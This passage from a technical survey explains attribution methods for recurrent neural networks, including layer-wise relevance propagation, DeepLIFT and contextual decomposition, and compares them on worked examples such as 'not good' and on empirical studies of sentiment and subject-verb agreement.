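5. **From the candidate to the words.** Inside the candidate's $\tanh$ is the sum $W_g x_T + V_g h_{T-1} + b_g$. The epsilon rule divides the candidate's relevance among the current word, the previous hidden state and the bias.

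The relevance of $h_{T-1}$ then passes through the previous output gate and $\tanh$ to $c_{T-1}$, where it is added to the share that came directly from $c_T$. The procedure repeats from step 3 for each earlier word, back to the first. Adding up the relevance of the entries in each word's vector gives that word's attribution.

As an invented example of how the paths combine, suppose a single memory entry is 0.8, of which 0.6 is new and 0.2 is old, and its relevance is 1. The new content receives 0.75 and the old memory 0.25. If the sum inside the candidate consists of 0.9 from the current word, −0.2 from the previous hidden state and 0.1 from the bias, these terms receive relevance of 0.844, −0.188 and 0.094 respectively. The previous hidden state passes its −0.188 back to the old memory, where it is added to the 0.25 and leaves 0.062 for all earlier words together.

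Forget gates determine how far back relevance reaches. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* analyses a simplified LSTM in which the candidate depends only on the current word, and finds that a word's relevance is proportional to the content it added to the cell times the product of all later forget gates. Unless those gates stay close to 1, only the last few words receive much relevance. This is the right result on this view of contribution, because the gates shrank the stored content by the same factor. The chapter nevertheless proposes LSTMs that are easier to explain, for example with the forget gate fixed at 1 and a candidate that is always positive, so that contributions do not fade or cancel out.

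### Why the gate receives nothing

A sum has parts that one can compare, but a product such as $0.119 \times 0.8$ does not. LRP needs a separate rule for products, and the one that Arras and colleagues proposed is the signal-take-all rule:

$$
R_{\text{gate}} = 0, \qquad R_{\text{signal}} = R_{\text{product}}
$$

Other researchers have proposed rules that give the gate a share.

Arras and colleagues argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. It controlled how much of the signal was kept, which determined the size of the product and therefore how much relevance the product receives from the layer above. If the gate was nearly closed, its signal receives little relevance. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* adds that the inventors of the LSTM introduced gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves.

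The chapter also derives the rule from deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that treats the relevance of a unit as a function of the values below it and divides it by means of a Taylor expansion. Let $z_g$ and $z_s$ be the values that enter the gate's sigmoid and the signal's $\tanh$. The chapter models the relevance of the product as

$$
\hat{R}(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g) \tanh(z_s)\, c
$$

where $c$ is a constant chosen to match the actual relevance. The expansion starts from a nearby point where this function is zero. A sigmoid is never zero, so the signal has to be, and the nearest such point is $(z_g, 0)$, with the gate left as it was. The linear term for the gate is then zero. The linear term for the signal is $\sigma(z_g)\, z_s\, c$.

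If the signal has no $\tanh$, this second term equals the whole relevance and the derivation is exact. In a standard LSTM, the derivation is approximate. The linear term exceeds the true value by 3% for $z_s = 0.3$, but is more than twice the true value for $z_s = 2$, because $\tanh(2)$ is 0.96. The rule assigns the signal the true value regardless of this error.

The derivation also depends on expanding around zero relevance, which amounts to comparing the actual signal with no signal. In "not good", most people care about the comparison between a nearly closed gate and an open one, and the product is not zero in either case. The derivation supports signal-take-all if one already accepts that an attribution should divide up the score from zero.

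### Gradient times input, and DeepLIFT

LRP is the same as gradient times input when it uses the epsilon rule with no stabilizer and the network's only nonlinearities are max pooling and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Arras and colleagues pointed this out in 2019 to correct some papers that had stated the equivalence without these conditions.

Gradient × input and LRP both multiply each input by a factor computed backwards through the layers. At an activation function $\phi$ with input $a$, gradient × input multiplies this factor by the slope $\phi'(a)$, while LRP without a stabilizer in effect multiplies it by the ratio $\phi(a)/a$. For ReLU, the slope and ratio are equal: both are 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. For $\tanh$ at $a = 2$, the slope is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.48. In an LSTM, the methods also differ because the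 gradient includes a word's effect on the gates, which the signal-take-all rule leaves out.

With the gates and these ratios fixed at their values for a given sentence, the LSTM is a linear function of its word vectors, and LRP without a stabilizer gives exactly weight times input for that function. The word relevances therefore add up to the score, apart from the biases' contribution. Holding these values fixed is also the main limitation, because the gates would have different values if a word in the sentence were changed.

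Poerner and colleagues describe the gates in these terms, as weights that belong to one time step. They used the same device to adapt DeepLIFT, a method that its inventors did not design for products. DeepLIFT explains the difference between the score for the sentence and the score for a baseline, here all-zero word vectors. With a bar for values from the baseline run, its rule is

$$
R_i = \sum_j \frac{(z_i - \bar{z}_i)\, w_{ij}}{z_j - \bar{z}_j + \epsilon\, \text{sign}(z_j - \bar{z}_j)} \, R_j
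$$

where $z_j$ is the value before the activation function. An ordinary bias is the same in both runs and drops out of the difference, so it takes no relevance. Treating gates as weights fits DeepLIFT less well than LRP, however, because a real weight is also the same in both runs and a gate generally isn't. In practice the two adapted methods were the most consistent of those that Poerner and colleagues compared.

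### What LRP found in a sentiment model

Arras and colleagues first applied LRP to a bidirectional LSTM trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The model had a hidden layer of size 60. Its accuracy on full test sentences was 46.3% with five sentiment classes and 82.9% with only positive and negative.

They repeated the ranking of words for "very positive" using LRP. The squared gradient had put "broken-down" at the top, whereas LRP's top ten included "funnier", "charm", "gorgeous" and "excellent", and its bottom ten included "wrong", "forgettable" and "nonsense". But LRP's top ten also included "screen" and "wall". The ranking alone doesn't show whether the model wrongly treats these words as praise, in which case the list is faithful, or whether the method made an error.

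A deletion test was more informative. It removed up to five words from each of the 1,849 sentences with at least ten words. In correctly classified sentences, removing the words with the highest relevance for the true class first reduced accuracy faster with LRP than with the squared gradient or a random order. In misclassified sentences, removing the words with the lowest relevance first raised accuracy most with LRP. The squared gradient was a weak baseline for misclassified sentences because it can't identify evidence against a class.

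Arras and colleagues also looked at where relevance falls in the 1,104 sentences with at least 19 words. For most classes, the second half of the sentence received most of it. Fading memory alone would not produce this pattern, because one of the two LSTMs reads the sentence backwards and would put more relevance at the beginning. They suggest that reviewers tend to introduce a film first and judge it at the end. For "neutral", relevance concentrated at both ends of the sentence, on the last words each LSTM read.

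### "Not good" under signal-take-all

In the small network constructed for "not good", the score of 0.095 is a gate of 0.119 times a signal of 0.8. The signal takes all the relevance, and it comes from "good":

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.336 | 0.095 | −0.241 |
| Erasure | −0.609 | 0.095 | −0.514 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 0 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

The attributions add up to the score, and "not" gets 0, the same as a word that the network ignores. This can be defended as accurate, because "good" supplies all 0.095 of the positive evidence in the score, and "not" reduces how much "good" supplies. But the attributions don't show that reduction. A reader who sees 0 and 0.095 can't tell that "good" would have scored 0.705 by itself.

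The better reply is that the example is unrealistic. In a trained LSTM, "not" also adds its own content to the memory, and the hidden state after "not" feeds into both the gates and, through $V_g h_{t-1}$, the candidate at "good". The memory and the candidate are both signal paths, so negation can travel along them and receive relevance there. In a bidirectional model, one of the LSTMs reads "good" first, so "not" supplies the signal and "good" influences the gate.

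The heat maps from the sentiment model support this reply. For the class "very negative", negators had positive relevance before words such as "funny" and "good", and negative relevance before "waste" and "horrible". In 2019, Arras and colleagues measured the pattern in phrases that they generated from lists of sentiment words, negations and intensifiers, again with signal-take-all. The table gives the average relevance of each word for the class that the model predicted:

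| Phrase type | Predicted class | Average relevance, in word order | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | Negative | 2.5, −1.4 | 213 |
| "very good" | Very positive | 1.1, 4.5 | 347 |
| "very bad" | Very negative | 0.8, 4.3 | 173 |
| "not very good" | Negative | 2.74, −0.34, −2.00 | 1,745 |

The negation counts as evidence for "negative" and the positive word as evidence against it. Intensifiers have the same sign as the word they strengthen but a much smaller value. These patterns are sensible, and they show that signal-take-all does not always assign negations zero relevance.

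However, the phrases are a favourable selection. "Not" and "good" are placeholders, and the negations actually used in the two-word phrases were "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor". Arras and colleagues kept only negations that the model classed as neutral by themselves and that turned at least 40% of their phrases negative. They then averaged only over the phrases that the model classed as negative, so the 2.5 describes cases in which the negation affected the model's prediction. They dropped negated negative words because the model classed 99% of those phrases as negative or very negative.

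The averages also don't show how much of the negation went through the gates. If part of it did, signal-take-all assigned none of that part to "not", so 2.5 understates the effect of "not" by an unknown amount.

### Subject–verb agreement in a language model

A heat map of a review is easy to accept because sentiment words have an obvious polarity. Hao used LRP on a question with a less obvious answer, whether an LSTM language model predicts the correct verb form by identifying the subject. The model had two layers of 650 units and was trained on English Wikipedia. Given "The keys on the table", it should score "are" above "is". Hao propagated the difference between the two scores and summed the relevance by grammatical role.

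The test sentences followed fixed templates. For each template, Hao compared the model's accuracy with the share of sentences in which the subject received the largest relevance, ignoring sign. Here are six of the ten conditions:

| Example (verb to predict last) | Correct verb form | Subject has most relevance |
|---|---|---|
| The senators laugh | 100% | 65% |
| The mechanic said the manager laughs | 96% | 55% |
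| The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 84% | 32% |
| The officers that the parents hate laugh | 69% | 16% |
| The farmers smile and swim | 99% | 25% |
| The senator knows many different foreign languages and is | 81% | 23% |

The two measures have a correlation of 0.65 across the ten conditions. In most templates, the subject also had more relevance than the other noun when the model was right, and the gap narrowed when it was wrong. Hao concludes that the model matches verbs with subjects and doesn't depend on accidental patterns in its training data. The exception is the template with "that the parents hate", where the other noun and its verb dominated and accuracy was low.

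With only ten conditions, a correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.9. Some of the low figures have good explanations. In "The farmers smile and", the relevance falls on "smile" and "and". Verbs joined by "and" normally agree with the same subject, so copying the number of the first verb is a sound strategy. The word "like" distorted other results because it can also be a preposition. Removing it raised accuracy on the template with "knows many different foreign languages" from 81% to 95%.

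The relevance of the determiners is harder to explain, because "The" is the same in the singular and the plural. Yet in the simplest template, where the only words are "The" and a noun, it outranked the noun in 35% of cases. Hao found that the relevances of a noun and its determiner tend to have opposite signs, and interprets this as the determiner adjusting the effect of the noun. The model does seem to use "The" as a cue. Capitalizing the first word of each sentence raised accuracy from 65% to 84% for sentences like the one about the surgeon, perhaps because the capital letter marks the first noun as the likely subject. But the epsilon rule also produces large shares of opposite sign when two terms nearly cancel, so some of the pattern could come from the method.

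Hao assumes that LRP is faithful and uses it to judge the model. Poerner and colleagues had used the same grammatical task in reverse. They assumed that an accurate model relies on the subject and judged attribution methods by whether they pointed to it. Because each study relies on the assumption that the other tests, together they show that LRP is fairly consistent with the hypothesis that accurate models rely on the subject, but they don't independently prove that LRP is faithful or that the hypothesis is true.

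### A summarizer with fifty nearly identical maps

Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019), in *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*, tried LRP on a harder task, summarizing news articles. Their model used a bidirectional LSTM to process the article and a second LSTM to generate the summary, with an attention mechanism between them. It had about 21 million parameters, and they trained it on 287,000 articles with summaries. They used signal-take-all throughout, including in the attention mechanism, and produced a separate saliency map of the article for each of the first 50 words of a summary.

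The 50 maps for an article were almost identical, even for unrelated words such as "the" and "investigation". They also had no relation to the attention weights, which varied greatly from word to word. In one example, the summary was about a video, but the maps did not highlight "video" in the article.

Tuckey and colleagues then averaged each word's absolute relevance over the 50 maps and deleted words from the article in order of this average. For one article, deleting the top words reduced the summary to a repeated placeholder for unknown words, while deleting the least relevant words left it readable. For another, removing the top 7% of words did about as much harm as removing the bottom 7%. They conclude that LRP captured the model's use of the input only in some cases, and that one could not tell which by looking at the maps.

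The study gives examples of these outcomes but does not report how often each occurred. The identical maps also do not prove that LRP failed. Tuckey and colleagues think that the writing LSTM got most of its information from the final state of the reading LSTM and very little through attention, and removing the relevance that flowed through attention hardly changed the maps. If they are right, a faithful method should produce similar maps. The model was also poor, and its summaries soon became repetitive.

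The choice of score may have contributed as well. Tuckey and colleagues propagated the raw score of each generated word. Anything in the article that raises the scores of all words equally has no effect on which word the model picks, but it would appear in every map. Hao's method cancels such effects by using the difference between the scores of "are" and "is". A summarizer has no single alternative word whose score can be subtracted, though one could use the runner-up. Tuckey and colleagues' deletion check would not reveal the problem, because it tests the average of the 50 maps, not whether a given map explains its own word.

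## Contextual decomposition: splitting the hidden state between a phrase and the rest

Erasure and relevance propagation both give each word a single number. In "used to be my favorite", "favorite" is praise, but the whole phrase is a complaint. A single number for "favorite" can represent only one of these facts. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "I do not dislike cabin cruisers", in which "dislike" is negative but "not dislike" isn't.

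Such phrases are the reason to use an LSTM. Murdoch and colleagues trained one on sentences from film reviews and compared it with a logistic regression, a linear model that adds up one fixed weight per word. The LSTM classified 87.2% of the sentences correctly and the linear model 83.2%. The linear model's weights already explain its predictions, so it doesn't need an attribution method. The LSTM's advantage presumably comes from how it combines words, but a list of word scores presents its prediction as a sum of separate contributions. On this view, an explanation should show what each phrase contributes by itself and what changes when phrases combine.

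Contextual decomposition (CD) uses the network's equations to separate a phrase's contribution from its interactions with the context. An LSTM combines words largely by multiplying signals by gates. If we write the gate and the signal as sums of parts from different words and multiply them out, some of the products involve only the phrase, and others are interactions between the phrase and its context.

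### Cell decomposition: what survives in memory

CD grew out of a simpler method. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, started from the update $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$ and applied it repeatedly, which turns the final cell state into a sum with one term per word:

$$
c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t, \qquad e_t = \Big( \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} f_j \Big) \odot i_t \odot g_t
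$$

The term $e_t$ is the content that the network wrote to memory at word $t$, reduced by every later forget gate. The output depends on the $\tanh$ of the whole sum, so they add the terms in reading order and credit each word with the step it causes:

$$
R_t = w_k \cdot \Big[ o_T \odot \Big( \tanh\big(\textstyle\sum_{j \le t} e_j\big) - \tanh\big(\textstyle\sum_{j < t} e_j\big) \Big) \Big]
$$

Murdoch and Szlam also tried a cruder score that uses the change in the actual cell state, $\tanh(c_t) - \tanh(c_{t-1})$, and so ignores later forgetting. Suppose one word raises a memory entry from 0 to 0.8, and the next word adds nothing but sets the forget gate to 0.5. The entry ends at 0.4, whose $\tanh$ is 0.380. Cell decomposition gives the two words 0.380 and 0, while the cruder score gives them 0.664 and −0.284. They found that the cruder scores were much noisier and marked many irrelevant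 words.

To test the scores, they extracted phrases that on average contributed much more to one class than to the other. They then built a classifier that searches a text for these phrases, in order of strength, and returns the class of the first match. They did the same for a task called WikiMovies, which asks questions about films and provides Wikipedia articles as the source of answers. The table gives the accuracy in per cent:

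| Classifier | Yelp reviews | Film reviews | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LSTM itself | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Phrases from cell decomposition | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Phrases from cell-state changes | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Phrases from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

The scores clearly carry information about the LSTM, although accounting for what the LSTM later forgets didn't help on the film reviews. Many of the phrase classifier's mistakes came from missing context. In "This is a great subject for a movie, but Hollywood has squandered the opportunity", it matched "is a great" and predicted "positive", whereas the LSTM correctly predicted "negative".

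Cell decomposition uses every gate at its actual value and gives no word credit for setting it. In the small network constructed for "not good", none of the memory from "not" survives and the network writes 0.095 at "good", so the attributions are 0 and 0.095, the same as under LRP with signal-take-all. In a full LSTM, cell decomposition captures even less of the context's influence than LRP does. The candidate $g_t$ depends partly on the previous hidden state, and LRP passes that share back to earlier words, but cell decomposition leaves it all with the current word. The cruder score does reflect one effect of a gate, because it assigns −0.284 to the word at which the memory was halved. If that word caused the forgetting, this is useful information that cell decomposition discards.

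### REAT: phrase scores from one pass

Du and colleagues use the same idea on the hidden state. Their method, REAT, assumes that each step keeps a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the old hidden state and adds something new. A phrase that runs from word $q$ to word $r$ then has the score

$$
R_{q:r} = w_k \cdot \Big[ \Big( h_r - \prod_{j=q}^{r} \alpha_j \odot h_{q-1} \Big) \odot \prod_{j=r+1}^{T} \alpha_j \Big]
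$$

The inner bracket is the hidden state after the phrase minus what remains of the state from before it. The last product is the fraction of that difference that survives to the end of the text. This description is exact for a GRU, with $\alpha_t = 1 - z_t$. For an LSTM, Du and colleagues use $\alpha_t = f_t \odot o_t / o_{t-1}$, which treats $\tanh(c_t)$ as if it were $c_t$. This approximation is good only when the values in the memory $c_t$ are small.

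One forward pass provides everything that the formula needs. To test it, Du and colleagues took 142 film reviews with two parts joined by "but", deleted the part with the higher score, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. These are the average falls for three of the methods:

| Method | GRU | LSTM | Bidirectional GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |
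| REAT without forgetting ($\alpha_t = 1$) | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |
| Gradient times input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |

Accounting for forgetting makes a clear difference. The improvement over gradient times input is large only for the LSTM, and the comparison did not include LRP or CD.

REAT's score for the phrase from word $q$ to word $r$, $R_{q:r}$, is exactly the sum of its words' scores, because the intermediate hidden states cancel. Phrase scores therefore add no information beyond the word scores, and the interaction between words is always zero. Context still affects the scores, because the hidden state changes differently at "good" after "not" than after "very", but REAT attributes the whole change to "good". The same cancellation makes the word scores add up to $w_k \cdot h_T$ for any choice of $\alpha_t$, even a wrong one, so this property is no evidence for the method.

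### Splitting every state in two

CD follows a chosen phrase through the forward pass. At every step it writes the hidden state and the cell state as a phrase part plus a rest part:

$$
h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t
$$

$\beta$ is the part due to the phrase alone, and $\gamma$ contains everything that involves any other word. Both parts of the hidden state and both parts of the cell state start at zero. The method computes each split from the previous one until it reaches $\beta_T$. The phrase's attribution for class $k$ is then $w_k \cdot \beta_T$, where $w_k$ are the class weights.

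Inside each gate and candidate is a sum of up to four terms: the current word's term, the terms from $\beta_{t-1}$ and $\gamma_{t-1}$, and the bias. The network applies $\sigma$ or $\tanh$ to this sum, so CD has to divide the result among the terms. Murdoch and colleagues call this linearization. They add the terms one at a time, record how much the function's value changes when each term arrives, and average the changes over all orderings. For two terms the formula is

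$$
L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2} \big( [\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)] + [\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)] \big)
$$

If $y_1 = 2$ and $y_2 = -1$, the network computes $\tanh(1) = 0.762$. Adding 2 before −1 raises the value from 0 to 0.964. Adding it after −1 raises the value from −0.762 to 0.762, a change of 1.523. The share of 2 is the average of these two changes, 1.244. The same calculation gives −1 a share of −0.482, and the two shares add up to 0.762.

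These shares are Shapley values in which the players are the terms inside a single unit, not the words of the sentence. Four terms have only 24 orderings, so calculating the values exactly takes little computation.

Once the gates and candidates are written as sums, CD multiplies them out. At the input gate, it assigns each product of a gate part and a candidate part to either the phrase or the rest, according to this table. The current word's contribution counts as phrase if the word is in the phrase and as rest otherwise.

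| Part of the gate | Candidate part from phrase | Candidate part from bias | Candidate part from rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| From phrase | Phrase | Phrase | Rest |
| From bias | Phrase | Rest | Rest |
| From rest | Rest | Rest | Rest |

The forget gate multiplies the old memory, which already consists of $\beta^c_{t-1}$ and $\gamma^c_{t-1}$. The product of $\beta^c_{t-1}$ with the gate parts from the phrase and the bias stays in the phrase part, and everything else goes to the rest. CD then adds the contributions from the two gates:

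$$
\begin{aligned}
\beta^c_t &= \big[ L_\sigma(\text{phrase}) + L_\sigma(b_f) \big] \odot \beta^c_{t-1} \\
&\quad + L_\sigma(\text{phrase}) \odot \big[ L_{\tanh}(\text{phrase}) + L_{\tanh}(b_g) \big] + L_\sigma(b_i) \odot L_{\tanh}(\text{phrase})
\end{aligned}
$$

In the first line $L_\sigma$ refers to the forget gate, and in the second line to the input gate. The rest's part, $\gamma^c_t$, is whatever remains of $c_t$. For the hidden state, CD linearizes the last $\tanh$ and multiplies both parts by the complete output gate, giving $\beta_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t)$ and $\gamma_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma^c_t)$. After the phrase ends, the same rules carry its part forward to the last word.

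### Rules that the authors chose because they worked

Two of these rules don't follow from the idea of a phrase acting alone. Murdoch and colleagues averaged only over orderings in which the bias comes first, because they "saw improvements" from doing so. They also left the output gate whole because splitting it did not improve their results. They don't say which measure they used. If they judged by how well the scores matched the sentiment of words and phrases, these choices may have made CD more plausible without making it more faithful.

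A sigmoid equals 0.5 when its input is zero, and some term has to receive this 0.5. If the bias comes first, its share can be $\sigma(b)$, the value of the gate when no word affects it. Words then receive credit only for moving the gate away from this value.

CD treats the output gate as signal-take-all LRP does, so no word receives credit or blame for the gate's scaling. CD therefore divides up the effects of only the other two gates, the input and forget gates.

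### "Not good" split into phrase and rest

In the constructed network, the gate at "good" is $\sigma(2 - 4h)$ and the signal is 0.8. The bias is 2, and since $h = 1$, the term from "not" is −4. When the bias is added first, its share of the gate is $\sigma(2) = 0.881$ and the share of "not" is $\sigma(-2) - \sigma(2) = -0.762$.

If the chosen phrase is "good", the signal belongs to the phrase. Its product with the bias's share is $0.881 \times 0.8 = 0.705$, which goes to the phrase part. Its product with the share of "not" is −0.609, which goes to the rest. For the phrase "not", the signal itself belongs to the rest, so the phrase part is zero. Here are all three splits, computed before rounding:

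| Chosen phrase | Phrase part | Rest part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.705 | −0.609 | 0.095 |
| "not" | 0 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| "not good" | 0.095 | 0 | 0.095 |

The interaction is $0.095 - 0.705 - 0 = -0.609$. In CD's scores, "good" is strongly positive, "not" contributes nothing by itself, and combining them removes almost all of the positive evidence. LRP doesn't show this removal, and erasure counts it in both words' scores. CD also works in the version with the more sensitive gate, where "good" still receives 0.705 and the interaction becomes −0.705.

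The two parts in each row add up to the score. The attributions of the separate words come from different splits and add up to 0.705 instead, because neither includes the interaction between the words. Arras and colleagues list the class score as the total that CD distributes, which is true for a single split but not for the attributions of separate words.

The example also favours CD, and changing either of the two empirical rules gives a different explanation. Averaging over both orderings, while leaving the 0.5 with the bias, lowers the bias's share of the gate from 0.881 to 0.741. The attribution of "good" then falls to 0.593 and the interaction shrinks to −0.497. If the network instead used its output gate to suppress "good", the score would still be 0.095 with "not" and 0.705 without it. But CD would not split that gate, so it would attribute only 0.095 to "good" and compute an interaction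 of zero.

### Costs and weak points

CD needs a separate forward pass for each phrase. Scoring every word of a 20-word sentence takes 20 passes, and scoring every phrase of consecutive words takes 210, whereas LRP and REAT score all the words at once. CD's equations are also specific to the LSTM. Arras and colleagues noted in 2019 that it was unclear how to compute CD for other recurrent architectures, although researchers had extended it to convolutional networks.

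Linearization is another weak point, especially under saturation. Suppose the terms inside a $\tanh$ are 5 and 0.5. The unit's value is almost exactly 1, and without the smaller term it would fall by less than 0.0001. CD still gives the smaller term a share of 0.231, because in one of the two orderings it comes first and raises the value from 0 to 0.462, which the network never computed for the sentence. Integrated gradients has a similar problem with partly faded words, but CD introduces it at every unit and every step, and the errors can build up along the sentence. Arras and colleagues suggest that saturated gates explain why CD failed on a task in which an LSTM subtracts one number from another.

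Murdoch and colleagues offer some evidence that the word scores are sensible. The scores correlate with the weights of the logistic regression at 0.76 on film reviews and 0.52 on Yelp reviews. The best competing methods were integrated gradients on film reviews (0.72) and cell decomposition on Yelp (0.56). Arras and colleagues object that the linear model ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use. This strong objection applies especially to CD, which removes the effect of context from a word's score by design. Its word scores should therefore resemble those of a model without context, whether or not CD divides up the LSTM correctly. The phrase and negation experiments by Murdoch and colleagues are closer to what CD is for.

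### Generalized contextual decomposition

The original CD gives a phrase no credit for anything that depends on how other words set the gates. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, argue that this loses relevant information. In "The boys near the car greet", the verb's form depends on "boys", but the words in between determine when the network needs that information.

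A phrase can lose much of its credit over a long gap. Suppose a forget gate has a bias of 1, later words hold the gate open at 0.95, and the phrase itself doesn't affect the gate. The bias's share of that 0.95 is $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. After ten words the memory still holds 60% of the phrase's content, but CD credits the phrase with only about 4% and assigns the other 56% to the rest.

Generalized CD lets the researcher choose which products count toward the phrase. For their main analysis, Jumelet and colleagues add the products in which the signal comes from the phrase and the gate's share from the rest. They still exclude the reverse case, in which the gate's share comes from the phrase and the signal from the rest. They took this asymmetry from signal-take-all LRP. They also assign to the phrase the products of two biases at steps inside the phrase, following a hierarchical extension of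 CD.

With this rule, the phrase in the forget-gate example keeps the full 60%. But in "not good", "good" gets the actual gate times the signal, 0.095, while "not" gets 0 and the interaction disappears. The rule can follow a plural subject across a long gap, but it hides the effect of a negation that works through a gate. Both rules divide the same hidden state exactly, so the equations alone don't determine which is right. A researcher has reason to prefer the generalized rule for tracing where the information in a prediction came from, and the original rule for seeing what context did to that information.

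Jumelet and colleagues also restored the full set of orderings. They argue that if the bias always comes first, its share is the same however large the other terms are, which makes its contribution too big.

They applied the method to an LSTM language model of the same size as Hao's, also trained on Wikipedia text. To see what each source of information could do alone, they discarded everything else from the final hidden state and checked whether the model still preferred the correct verb form. The table gives the accuracy in per cent:

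| Subject and intervening noun | Full model | Subject only | Biases only | Subject without bias products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, none | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| Plural, none | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

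A plural subject alone is enough for the model to predict the plural verb, but a singular subject alone is often not enough for it to predict the singular. The model's biases alone, however, favor the singular most of the time. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model predicts the singular by default and predicts a plural only when it has evidence for one. This default doesn't simply reflect frequency in the training text, where the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common as the singular forms.

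The size of the effect depends on the ordering rule. With the bias first, a singular subject in the simplest sentences is enough in 100% of cases rather than 73.3%, and its accuracy without bias products falls to 7.7% rather than 69.7%. Jumelet and colleagues noticed the impact of this choice only after reviewers had read the paper. The default appears under both rules, so the conclusion looks sound, but how much of a singular prediction comes from the subject depends on how the terms are ordered.

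They found a similar default for gender. They compared the model's scores for "he" and "she" after openings such as "The father likes the woman, because", using 500 sentences for each combination of genders. The model scored "he" higher in all sentences with two men and in 1.2% of those with two women. With one of each, "he" scored higher in 58.6% of sentences when the man was the subject and in 37.0% when he was the object. The biases alone favoured "he" in every sentence. When job titles replaced the gendered words, "he" scored higher in 84.6% of sentences even if both jobs were stereotypically female. The model seems to treat a stereotypically male job as evidence for "he", but not a stereotypically female job as enough evidence for "she". Here the default is also the more common form, since "he" was nearly four times as frequent as "she" in the training text.

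These defaults don't belong to any word, so a list of word scores would leave them out. LRP also assigns part of the relevance to the biases, but researchers usually treat that share as a remainder, whereas Generalized CD lets them study it.

### Contextual decomposition in transformers

In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) extended CD to transformers, in which attention heads move information between positions in the text. Attention multiplies values by weights that depend on context, and their version, CD-T, puts only products of phrase weights and phrase values in the phrase part. They use it mainly to trace the effect of one attention head on another, so the "phrase" is now the difference between a head's output and its average output. On three standard tasks, CD-T recovered the sets of heads, or circuits,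 that other researchers had identified by hand, with an average ROC AUC of 97%, where 50% is chance. It took seconds, while one competing method often took hours. However, its score for the effect of one head on another has no sign. *DePass* (2025) also splits hidden states during the forward pass, into as many components as the researcher wants. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses CD-T to find a circuit for a task in one language and then adapts that circuit to languages with little training data. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) discusses a medical use, in which CD-T selects attention heads in a model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports. Words are then ranked by how much the selected heads attend to them, which doesn't show the class that a word supports.

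## Dividing credit when a gate multiplies a signal

An LSTM multiplies a gate by a signal three times at every word, and attribution methods differ in how they divide credit for even one such product.

Suppose one word sets a gate to $a = 0.5$, another supplies a signal of $b = 0.8$, and the product is $z = a \times b = 0.4$. If the network had added the two values, each word would have supplied an identifiable part of the total. In the product, neither word supplies anything without the other, so the arithmetic doesn't determine how to share the 0.4:

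| Method | Gate | Signal | Joint term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.8 |
| Erasure | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.8 |
| LRP, half rule | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.4 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 0 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |
| CD | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The slope of $z$ with respect to the gate $a$ is $b$, so gradient times input gives the gate $b \times a$, which is the whole product. The same calculation gives the signal the whole product too. Erasure also gives each factor the whole product, because setting either one to zero makes the product zero. *MambaLRP* (2024), which adapts LRP to a newer family of sequence models, calls this a "spurious doubling of relevance". The doubling is an error only if attributions have to add up to the score, which the counterfactual view behind erasure doesn't require.

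The rules in the first, third and fourth rows all come from gradient times input, but they differ in what they hold constant when computing the gradient. Treating half of the product as a constant, as *MambaLRP* does, gives the half rule. Treating the gate as a constant gives signal-take-all, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves.

### Three rules that give the gate a share

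Let $z_g$ be the gate, $z_s$ the signal and $R$ the relevance of their product. The proportional rule divides $R$ according to the size of the two factors:

$$
R_g = \frac{z_g}{z_g + z_s}\, R, \qquad R_s = \frac{z_s}{z_g + z_s}\, R
$$

The absolute-value rule uses $|z_g|$ and $|z_s|$ in the same formula. The half rule gives each factor $R/2$.

Arras and colleagues credit the proportional rule to Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, who used LRP to trace how much each context word contributed to the hidden states of a translation model. They also credit it to Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, who derive a version of it from a Taylor expansion. For two positive factors and a starting point $(a, a)$, the product is exactly

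$$
x_1 x_2 = a^2 + a(x_1 - a) + a(x_2 - a) + (x_1 - a)(x_2 - a)
$$

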